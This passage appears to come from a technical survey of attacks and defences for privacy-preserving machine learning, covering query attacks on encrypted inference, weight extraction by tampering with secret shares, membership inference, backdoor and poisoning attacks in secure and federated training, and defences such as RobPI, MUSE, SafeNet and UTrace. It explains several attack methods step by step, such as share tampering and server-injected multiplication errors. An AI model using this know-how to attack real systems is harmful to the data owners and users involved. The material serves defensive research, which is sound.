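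Xue and colleagues also propose a stronger query attack and a defence, which they call PI-Attack and RobPI. Their example is a face-recognition login, where an ordinary user tries to make the system identify them as an administrator. PI-Attack works as follows:

1. Rewrite the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine.
2. Add a little of the broadest pattern and request the new scores.
3. Keep the change if the right label's score falls. Otherwise try subtracting the pattern.
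4. Repeat with the next pattern, using gradually smaller steps.

The broad patterns come first because they are more likely to contain a change that works. These are the results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Success, any wrong label | Success, chosen label | Average queries, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 85.64% | 71.56% | 301.6 |
| SimBA | 78.28% | 73.98% | 302.4 |
| PI-Attack | 94.38% | 94.22% | 201.5 |

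Xue and colleagues claim that PI-Attack needs 3 to 8 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. Their table shows only a third fewer when the attacker wants a particular label, and all three attacks used about 100 queries when any wrong label would do. The counts are also hard to interpret because, for a particular label, the older attacks average about 300 queries, the maximum allowed, even though most attempts succeeded. They may have continued after finding an adversarial example. The higher success rate is better supported than the reduction in queries.

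The systems Xue and colleagues discuss, such as CryptoNets and LoLa, rely on homomorphic encryption, but PI-Attack uses only inputs and scores, so it should work equally well on a secret-sharing protocol that returns scores. They call the attacker a malicious client, but this client follows the protocol, so even a protocol with full security against malicious parties would allow the attack.

RobPI adds fresh Gaussian noise to every score before the client receives it. The attacker has to compare the scores from two queries, and the noise can reverse the comparison. If the true difference is A and the noise has standard deviation σ, this happens with probability

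½ − ½ erf(|A| / 2σ)

Here erf is the error function, a standard function for normal distributions. With σ = 0.1, the value used in the tests, and a true difference of 0.02, the comparison is wrong 44% of the time. Ordinary users hardly notice the noise, because the top two scores usually differ by more than 0.5, and the noise reverses a gap of 0.5 only about once in 5,000 queries.

Earlier defences added noise to the input instead. This works badly on networks for encrypted inference, which replace ReLUs with polynomials such as squaring, because the noise fades as it passes through the layers. The table gives the share of attacks that failed on CIFAR-10. The attacks used about 200 queries when trying to cause any wrong label and 300 when trying to cause a chosen one.

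| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attacks defeated, any wrong label | Attacks defeated, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | 72.86% | 2.03% | 39.22% |
| Adversarial training | 67.88% | 49.08% | 86.20% |
| RobPI | 74.10% | 56.17% | 88.04% |
| RobPI, also trained with noise | 74.55% | 63.36% | 91.88% |

Xue and colleagues describe the 91.88% as a reduction in attack success, but it is the share of attacks that failed. The reduction was close to that, at 91%, as success fell from 94.22% to 8.12%. More importantly, these figures are for attacks that aimed for a chosen label. When any wrong label would do, 37% of attacks still succeeded. The comparison with adversarial training also favours RobPI, because adversarial examples made up only 10% of the training data and came from SimBA instead of PGD.

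An attacker can try to average the noise away by sending each image several times. With 100 copies, the noise in the average is ten times smaller, and the chance of a wrong comparison falls from 44% to 8%. An attack with 200 steps would then take about 20,000 queries. Xue and colleagues tested averaging with up to five copies but kept the total at 300 queries. The defence rate fell from 91.88% to 83.52% with three copies and returned to 91.98% with five, because five copies leave the attacker only 60 steps. These tests don't establish how well RobPI would work against an attacker with a larger query budget. Xue and colleagues also claim that RobPI makes attackers use over ten times as many queries, but the attacks in these tests never had that many.

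The paper suggests two ways to counter an attacker who averages out the noise over repeated copies of an image. One is to use noise with an average of 3 instead of 0, which raised the defence rate from 83.52% to 90.74%. It's unclear why this helped, because the 3 cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The other is to add the noise one layer earlier, which raised the rate only to 85.77% and lowered clean accuracy to 70.83%. An ordinary service could instead store its first reply to each image and repeat it, which would make exact copies useless to the attacker, but a server that can't read the images can't easily recognise copies.

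RobPI therefore makes query attacks harder if the service also limits queries. It does not protect against an attacker who builds adversarial examples on a substitute model, because that attacker never reads the scores.

### Stealing the weights through the protocol

Some secure inference protocols hide a model's weights less well than an ordinary prediction service does. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that a malicious client can extract the weights under many semi-honest protocols. These protocols split every intermediate value in the network between the client and the server, and the client can tamper with its shares.

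Suppose the value entering a ReLU is −3, which is 98 modulo 101. The client holds 40 and the server holds 58. Normally the ReLU would turn −3 into 0 and erase the information. A dishonest client proceeds as follows:

1. It reports 50 instead of 40, which raises the hidden value from −3 to 7.
2. The ReLU leaves 7 unchanged and returns new shares, say 90 to the client and 18 to the server.
3. The client subtracts 10 from its new share. The shares are now 80 and 18, which represent −3 again.

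The client has removed the ReLU without learning the hidden value or alerting the server. Without its ReLUs, a network performs only multiplications and additions, so the client can work out the weights by solving linear equations. The attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box extraction method. In a presentation of the work, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues add that the attack recovers the weights exactly and that they ran it on networks 100 times deeper than the earlier method could handle.

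A client with the exact weights can run projected gradient descent (PGD) locally, so the objection that the gradients are hidden no longer applies. The extra messages exchanged to keep the computation private have given a black-box attacker white-box access.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues responded with MUSE, a protocol that uses authenticated shares. It releases usable garbled-circuit labels for a ReLU only if the client's share matches its tag, so a client that changes its share from 40 to 50 can't continue. Once the input was available, MUSE took 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as Delphi, a similar semi-honest protocol. The preparation beforehand was more of a problem because it required about 20 times as much communication as Delphi's.

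Later systems give the same guarantee with much less overhead. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reduced communication by a factor of 23 to 29 and ran up to 11.4 times faster than MUSE. It uses the random labels from the garbled circuit to mask the tagged results, which avoids many computationally heavy multiplications. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) simplified the circuit further. A ReLU multiplies a number by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise, so the circuit finds only the sign, and a more efficient protocol does the multiplication. This and faster linear layers made whole models run 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than under SIMC.

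SIMC's security proof doesn't cover every way of speeding it up. Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026) found in *CRISP* that combining SIMC with reusable garbled circuits, which keep the same labels for several inputs, can reveal the values entering and leaving each ReLU. The client then knows the inputs and outputs of a linear layer and can estimate its weights by ordinary regression. In their test on one layer, the estimate's mean squared error was below 0.0001. Their protocol avoids the problem by replacing garbled circuits with function secret sharing, and cut communication by up to 94% compared with SIMC.

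All four systems still assume a semi-honest server, but that assumption can fail too. *SONNI* (2025) considers a setting where an outside server computes on encrypted data for a client and a model owner. A dishonest server could encrypt the model's weights and send them to the client in place of the answer without being detected. Many new protocols don't protect against dishonest clients either. *SecMoE* (2026), for example, defines privacy only against semi-honest clients.

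Even a perfect defence against extraction leaves the attacker with black-box access. MUSE and its successors ensure that the client learns only the model's answers, which are enough to carry out PI-Attack.

### Certified models under secure computation

A robustness certificate proves that no change in the perturbation set alters a network's answer. If a secure protocol computes that same network correctly, then no such change alters the protocol's answer either. However, the two guarantees often apply to different networks.

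Private inference usually changes the network by rounding numbers and substituting simpler functions. Replacing ReLU with squaring, for example, changes the output for −2 from 0 to 4. SecureML's three-piece substitute for the sigmoid returns 1 for an input of 0.5, while the sigmoid returns 0.62. A certificate for the original network doesn't cover a network with these substitutes, even one retrained to the same accuracy.

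*Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) aims for accuracy close to the original network's. This is a sensible goal for ordinary use, but it is not enough for a robustness certificate, because two networks with the same average accuracy can still classify a particular input, such as an altered stop sign, differently.

The safest approach is to certify the rounded and approximated network that the protocol runs. Designers can instead prove that every score stays within some distance η of the original network's score, for every input in the perturbation set. The approximation could then lower the top score by up to η and raise the runner-up by up to η, so the original certificate still holds if the proven margin between them is more than 2η. For example, a margin of 0.05 is enough when η = 0.01. But polynomial substitutes are often accurate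 only over a limited range, and an attacker may be able to push values outside it.

Some rounding errors are also random. SecureML's way of cutting off surplus digits has a small chance of giving a badly wrong result. By Liao and colleagues' formula, that chance is at most one in 2³¹, or about one in two billion, with 64-bit arithmetic and values of up to 32 bits. A network that cuts off digits a million times per run could therefore go wrong in up to about one run in 2,000. An attacker can't easily choose when this happens, but the combined guarantee has to include that probability.

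Randomised smoothing avoids the mismatch between networks because its proof holds for any function, including the approximated one. However, whoever adds the noise must be honest, because a hostile client could leave it out. The noise also has to be accurate. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes networks that the standard procedure certifies at chosen points even though adversarial examples lie close by. Its corrected procedure takes almost no extra computation for images.

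The client also needs to know that the server is using the certified model. A server can follow the protocol and still use a different model, because the weights are its private input. *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) lets the client check by mixing public samples with known answers into several copies of each real query and shuffling everything. The server can cheat unnoticed only if it answers the public samples correctly and gives the same wrong answer to every copy of a query, without knowing which inputs are which.

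This test catches an inaccurate model but may miss a fragile one. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network would do better on it than most certified networks, because its clean accuracy is higher. It would be better for an auditor to certify the weights and for the server to publish a cryptographic commitment to them, which binds it to those weights without revealing them. The protocol could then verify that the server's input matches the commitment, though this would take more computation.

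### What robust training reveals about its data

Adversarial training can weaken privacy. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, a correct guess reveals that someone was a patient there.

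The simplest method guesses that an image was in the training data when the model gives the right label a high probability. Song and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of training and test images, so random guessing would be right half the time. On CIFAR-10, the best attack was right 57.4% of the time for an ordinary network and 75.7% for one trained with PGD. All six robust training methods they tried, including three designed to produce certificates, increased the leak of membership information. In the worst case, on a set of face photographs, the attacker's advantage over random guessing was 4.5 times as large as for an ordinary network.

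The cause is closely related to robust overfitting. The PGD-trained network classified 96% of its training images correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images. An attacker can therefore alter an image and check whether the model still classifies it correctly.

Secure computation doesn't prevent this leak, because the model's answers reveal the information. The simple method, which uses only the model's probability for an unaltered image, was right 74.9% of the time on the same network. Returning only labels may not help much. Based on the 96% and 47% figures, guessing "member" whenever the right label survived the attack would be correct about 75% of the time. That calculation assumes PGD, which requires the model's weights, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can also infer membership from labels alone, by testing how much an image can be changed before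 its label changes.

The size of the leak probably depends on how the model is trained. Training on large synthetic datasets, which reduces robust overfitting, may also reduce the leak. The synthetic images could still reveal something about the real photographs used to train the image generator.

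## Poisoned data and dishonest parties in joint training

Several vehicle companies might want to train one traffic-sign detector on all their driving data without showing that data to each other. With secure computation, each company splits its records into shares, and a few servers train the model on the shares. A company can spoil the result by contributing poisoned records while otherwise following the protocol, and a server can spoil it by cheating during training, even if all the records are honest.

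Designers of secure training systems often leave poisoned data, dishonest parties or both out of their threat models. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) excludes poisoning "in line with related works". *PrivDNN* (2026) assumes that everyone follows the protocol, but concedes that this may be unrealistic in practice.

### One poisoned owner in twenty

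Chaudhari and colleagues measured how much damage one dishonest data owner can do. They divided pictures of handwritten 1s and 7s among 20 owners and trained a simple classifier under secure computation. One owner added 100 pictures of 1s with the top-left pixel turned white and labelled them as 7s. The model classified every 1 in the attack test as a 7 when that pixel was white. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 99%, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

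They also tried a targeted attack, which needs no trigger. The owner picks test pictures in advance and trains the model to get those wrong. A single attacker among the 20 owners succeeded on 98% of the chosen pictures when they were easy to classify and on 94% when they were hard. Across all the experiments, the attack succeeded more than 83% of the time. It was less stealthy than the backdoor here, because overall accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points.

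In ordinary training, an engineer could look through the data and notice that many 1s are labelled 7, but servers that hold only shares of the data can't. They can run an automatic check inside the protocol, but someone has to choose it in advance, and it takes far more computation than the same check on plain data. As with altered images, security against malicious parties doesn't help.

### Separate models and a vote

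Chaudhari and colleagues' defence, SafeNet, avoids mixing the data at all:

1. Each owner trains a model on its own data, outside the protocol, and holds back a tenth of the data for validation.
2. The owners send the servers shares of their models and validation examples.
3. The servers compute each model's accuracy on the combined validation examples and drop any model that falls below a threshold.
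4. The remaining models vote on each new input, also under secure computation.

The filter removes models with low overall accuracy. A well-made backdoored model is accurate on ordinary data and passes the filter, so the defence depends mainly on the vote. A poisoned owner has only one vote, however badly it corrupts its model.

Suppose 15 of 20 models answer "stop sign" and 5 answer "speed limit". Each model that an attacker converts narrows the gap by two votes. After four conversions the vote is 11 to 9 and the answer is still "stop sign", but a fifth makes it a tie. In general, if the winner has c₁ votes and the runner-up c₂, the answer survives any corruption of up to

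⌈(c₁ − c₂)/2⌉ − 1

owners, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A unanimous vote of 20 survives nine. This is a certificate like those for altered images, except that the perturbation set contains every possible change to a few owners' models.

Large majorities require accurate models. If t of m owners are poisoned and the honest models are wrong with probability p, the honest models cast about (m − t)(1 − p) correct votes, which must exceed m/2. Rearranging gives

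t < m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))

With 20 owners, the vote can tolerate eight poisoned owners if the error rate is 10%, but only five if it is 30%. The proof assumes that the honest models make independent errors, which is optimistic because models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same difficult pictures.

On the 1s and 7s, the backdoor attack never succeeded with up to nine of the 20 owners poisoned. With one poisoned owner, the success rate of the targeted attack on hard pictures fell from 94% to 21%, and some of that 21% was ordinary error. Protection was weaker on harder problems. With all ten digits and nine poisoned owners, a worst-case attacker could succeed up to half the time. On CIFAR-10 with ten owners, accuracy was 62.8% without poisoning and, in the worst case, 51.9% with one poisoned owner and 39.8% with two.

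SafeNet also makes training faster, because the owners do most of the work on plain data. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of clothing using four servers and a protocol secure against malicious parties. Ten passes through the data took nearly four hours for a single joint model, while SafeNet took six minutes, a 39-fold improvement. Predictions took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because every model has to run. If all the owners start from the same pretrained network and retrain only its last layer, the servers can run the shared part once, and predictions take about 1.6 times as long as with a single model.

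The main drawback is that no model learns from another owner's data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about two points lower than with training on the combined data, and it fell as the owners' data became less alike. If only one company's cars have driven in snow, that company has just one vote on how to classify a snow-covered sign.

### A server that adds errors

The other opponent is a server that cheats during training. Jagielski and colleagues studied protocols that are secure only against semi-honest parties. In nearly all of these, a cheating server can add a number of its choice to the result of a multiplication. For example, if the servers multiply hidden values of 5 and 7, the cheating server can add 3 to make the result 38 instead of 35. It doesn't learn the 5, the 7 or the result.

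Training consists largely of multiplications, including those that produce the gradient. A server that adds errors to these multiplications can push the model's weights in a chosen direction without seeing the weights. To find a useful direction, the attacker can train a similar model on its own data and compute how poisoned examples would change it. On linear classifiers, this attack planted backdoors that worked almost every time and lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 points on average. Two separately trained neural networks can have very different weights, so a direction found on one may be useless on the other. For small networks, the attack instead made a single neuron respond to the backdoor's trigger. This backdoor also worked very reliably, and accuracy fell by up to 4 points.

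The same kind of error can make the finished model leak its training data. Jagielski and colleagues tested membership inference, allowing one false alarm per 1,000 records outside the training set. On one dataset, it identified 3% of the training records after honest training and 76% after a server tampered with the training. They could also recover whole training images, with an average error of 1.7% of the brightness range. The image recovery attack ruined the model, so the owners would notice, but only after the data had leaked.

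A server can also work with an owner whose data is poisoned. In one test with a linear classifier, the poisoned records alone changed the model's answer on 8% of the targeted examples. When the server exaggerated the effect of those records, the share rose to 100%, and the model's overall accuracy didn't change.

The other servers can't see these errors in their shares, so the usual check is the finished model's accuracy, which reveals only large damage. The risk to its reputation deters an established company from cheating only if it stands a real chance of getting caught, though people sometimes cite that risk to defend semi-honest protocols.

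Protocols secure against malicious parties stop all of these attacks, because checks such as authenticated shares expose the added error before anyone releases the model. But they are slower. In Chaudhari and colleagues' three-server tests, one pass through the data for a linear classifier took 2.6 seconds with semi-honest security and 32.5 seconds with malicious security. Adding a fourth server reduced the time with malicious security to 5.3 seconds. Training doesn't have to finish within milliseconds, so the extra time seems worthwhile.

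As a partial defence, Jagielski and colleagues also suggest applying malicious security only to the step that turns scores into probabilities, which takes less than 1% of the computing time in one system. This would stop the membership and collusion attacks but not the errors that plant backdoors directly. Their experiments all simulated the protocols on unencrypted data with small models. They expect the attacks to work on larger models but haven't tested this.

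Owners who use SafeNet need malicious security too, because on a semi-honest protocol a cheating server could tamper with the vote.

### Federated learning and hidden updates

Sending shares of all the training data is impractical for a fleet of a million cars. In federated learning, each client (a car, a phone or a company) trains the current model on its own data and sends the server an update, which is a set of proposed changes to the model's weights. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and sends the new version back. The raw data never leaves the client, but an update can still reveal a lot about that data.

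Secure aggregation solves this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server. Suppose three cars have updates of 5, 7 and 9, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. Each pair of cars shares a secret random number, which one car adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The numbers are 40 for the first and second cars, 13 for the first and third, and 77 for the second and third.

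- The first car sends 5 + 40 + 13 = 58.
- The second sends 7 − 40 + 77 = 44.
- The third sends 9 − 13 − 77 = −81, which is 20 modulo 101.

The three messages add up to 122, or 21 modulo 101, which is the sum of the updates because the random numbers cancel. If a car loses its connection halfway through, its random numbers no longer cancel, so the cars also give each other secret shares that let the remaining cars remove those numbers.

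This protects the cars' privacy, but it doesn't stop a client from sending a harmful update, as *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose five clients send 1, 2, 2, 3 and 50 as the change to one weight. The average is 11.6, mostly because of the last client. If the server could read the five numbers, it might use their median, 2, instead, but it learns only their total, 58.

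Robust aggregation rules, such as the median, limit the influence of bad updates. Another rule, the trimmed mean, drops the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest, and a third, Multi-Krum, leaves out whole updates that are far from the others. All three compare clients' updates with each other, which secure aggregation prevents. Norm bounding is easier to combine with secrecy because it only limits the length of each update, and a client can prove that its update is short enough.

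### Proofs about updates nobody can read

The client does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. These proofs are hard to make practical for phones and cars. In EIFFeL, an early system, each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients. Another system, RoFL, is lighter but has to abort when it detects cheating, so one malicious client could keep stopping the training.

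*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a system that can exclude cheating clients and continue. Each client encrypts its update, and the server adds them up. A small committee of clients then helps the server obtain the sum of the encryption keys, which decrypts only the sum of the updates. The keys are much shorter than the updates, so this second sum takes little communication. Clients prove that they performed each step correctly and that their updates are within the size limit.

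Armadillo needs three rounds of messages, however many clients take part. The best earlier system with the same guarantee, ACORN-robust, needs 9 to 13 rounds with 1,000 clients. The server has to wait for slow devices in every round, so fewer rounds save time, and Armadillo was up to 8.9 times faster overall. The privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, though it may collude with some clients.

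A server might also apply the robust rule dishonestly, for example by throwing out a competitor's updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) requires the server to publish a proof that it applied the rule correctly. The server measures whether the updates point in similar directions, excludes those that fall below a threshold and takes a weighted average of the rest. The proof hides the updates and even the number of rejected clients. The rule uses only simple algebra and comparisons, which keeps the proof manageable.

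### Attacks that pass the checks

Ma and colleagues guarantee that malicious clients can affect the sum only by misreporting their inputs within the permitted range. Misreporting within that range can still halt training. Suppose 100 clients send updates with a maximum length of 1, and 20 of them are malicious. If all 20 push directly against the useful direction, they move the average by 0.2. The honest updates may be just as long, but much of their content reflects quirks of each client's data and cancels out in the average. If each honest update contributes only 0.25 in the useful direction, the 80 honest clients also move the average by 0.2, which the attackers cancel without exceeding the limit.

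Recent attacks exploit the normal differences between honest clients' updates. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) assumes that malware has infected 20% of the clients and that the infected devices never communicate with each other. Each infected device computes an honest update and then shifts it in a harmful direction. The shift must be no larger than the normal differences. The device can't see other clients' updates, so it estimates those differences from how much the shared model changed in earlier rounds, which every client can observe.

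These are the results on handwritten digits for the stronger of the two versions they tested.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack | Points lost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.0% | 81.4 |
| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 |
| SignGuard | 95.3% | 81.2 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 |

SignGuard and FLAME, two newer and more elaborate filters, did hardly better than a plain average on this dataset, while the older median lost 12 points. FLTrust, which compares every update with one that the server computes from a small set of clean data, held up best. Mouri and colleagues object that federated learning is supposed to work without the server holding any client data. That matters for a phone keyboard, but a vehicle company could collect clean data with its own test cars. Mouri and colleagues didn't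 run the attack under secure aggregation, where most of these rules would be hard to apply.

The strongest reason to doubt such results is that they assume 20% of clients are compromised. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, note that Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, had about a billion installations, so an attacker who needed a quarter of the clients would have to control 250 million phones. With 1% of clients compromised, robust rules, including simple norm bounding, kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most tests. Plain averaging was less reliable. On one set of handwritten characters, attackers who compromised 0.01% of clients and manipulated their updates directly reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%.

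Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that when up to about a hundred organisations train together, poisoned data meant to lower the model's overall accuracy is completely ineffective, even with plain averaging. This finding doesn't extend to backdoors, such as one that makes cars misread only the stop signs with a particular sticker, because a backdoor leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged. It therefore doesn't contradict the SafeNet experiments, where one owner in 20 was enough to plant a backdoor.

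### Tracing the poisoner afterwards

Some poison will get through, so when the model makes a suspicious mistake, it would help to find out who supplied the poison. An earlier tool called Camel removes each owner's influence from the model in turn and checks whether the mistake disappears. This can fail if two owners supply the same poison, because removing one owner's influence leaves the other's in place.

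*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the gradient that each training example produced during training with the gradient of the misclassified input. If the two point in nearly the same direction, learning from that example pushed the model towards the mistake. Each owner's score is the average similarity across its most suspicious examples, usually 32, because averaging over all its examples would hide the poison. If 32 of an owner's 5,000 examples score 0.9 and the rest score zero, the overall average is only 0.006. The servers calculate the scores under secure computation and reveal them for owners, not for individual records.

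With ten owners and an ordinary backdoor on CIFAR-10, UTrace correctly flagged 99.8% of poisoners when there was one and 95.5% when there were four. It wrongly flagged at most 0.02% of innocent owners. It did much worse on clean-label attacks, in which the attacker makes faint changes to correctly labelled pictures. For one such attack, Witches' Brew, it flagged a lone poisoner half the time and never flagged any when there were four. Still, a guilty owner was always at the top of the suspicion ranking. For attacks like this, investigators could use the ranking to decide where to look first, but it would be weak grounds for a penalty.

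Tracing one mistake took 187 to 217 seconds on a fast local network with malicious security, or about 45 seconds with semi-honest security. Over a long-distance connection, the malicious version took about six hours, which is acceptable for an investigation. Computing and storing the training gradients beforehand took much longer. With malicious security, it took 1,372 hours, or about eight weeks, even on the local network. Rose and colleagues warn that the method relies on the poison's gradients matching those of the mistake, and that an attacker might find a way to prevent that match.

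### Hiding which party a record came from

Poisoned data can work without a secret trigger. *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Hayes and Ohrimenko, 2019) describes a bank that alters its records to link some group of customers with rejected mortgage applications. Other banks that use the joint model then turn those customers away, and the dishonest bank can sign them up. In tests with ten parties, contaminating 5% of the training records raised the share of affected cases that received the attacker's label from 0% to 22% on census data and from 0% to 37% on news articles. The joint model was still more accurate than any party's own model, so the other parties had a reason to accept it.

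Their remedy is called adversarial training, but it doesn't use PGD or altered images. A second network is trained to predict, from the main model's output, which party supplied the record. The main model is trained to do its task well while making those predictions less accurate. A false pattern that occurs in only one party's data would help the second network, so the training discourages the main model from using it. The trainer doesn't have to know which party is dishonest or which pattern it planted.

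On the census data, this method reduced contamination almost to the level of a model trained without the bad records. It still reduced contamination when the attacker controlled seven of the ten parties. It also improved privacy: with nine parties, an attacker could identify the source of a training record 64.2% of the time after normal training, but only 19.3% of the time after training with this method. Guessing would succeed 11.1% of the time.

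The model may also unlearn genuine differences between the parties' data. A company whose cars drive in the mountains may have real patterns in its data that nobody else has. Hayes and Ohrimenko acknowledge that the ideal solution may not exist in such cases. When they gave each party the records of a different occupation, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but road data from different climates could differ much more. They relied on a trusted central server, for example one using secure hardware. Training two competing networks under secure computation instead would take considerably longer.

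### From phones to fleets

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues listed three large deployments: Gboard, speech recognition for Apple's Siri and credit scoring at the Chinese bank WeBank. None involves vehicles, drones or robots. The experiments on poisoning and cheating servers used data such as digits, clothing, news articles and census records, so their results apply to fleets only by analogy.

Imperial College London's research group on the subject warns that training data increasingly comes from connected devices that attackers can easily compromise. A fleet of cars is probably easier to attack than a billion phones in one respect, because the cars often run identical software and a flaw that lets an attacker into one may let the same attacker into all of them. A fleet therefore can't be assumed to have the low percentage of compromised clients that makes phone keyboards safe. When a handful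 of companies train together, a single dishonest member makes up 10% or 20% of the clients.

Fleet operators can use their own test cars to collect the clean data that FLTrust needs. They can also delay a new model's release while they test it, although ordinary accuracy tests will miss a backdoor if the operators don't know its trigger.
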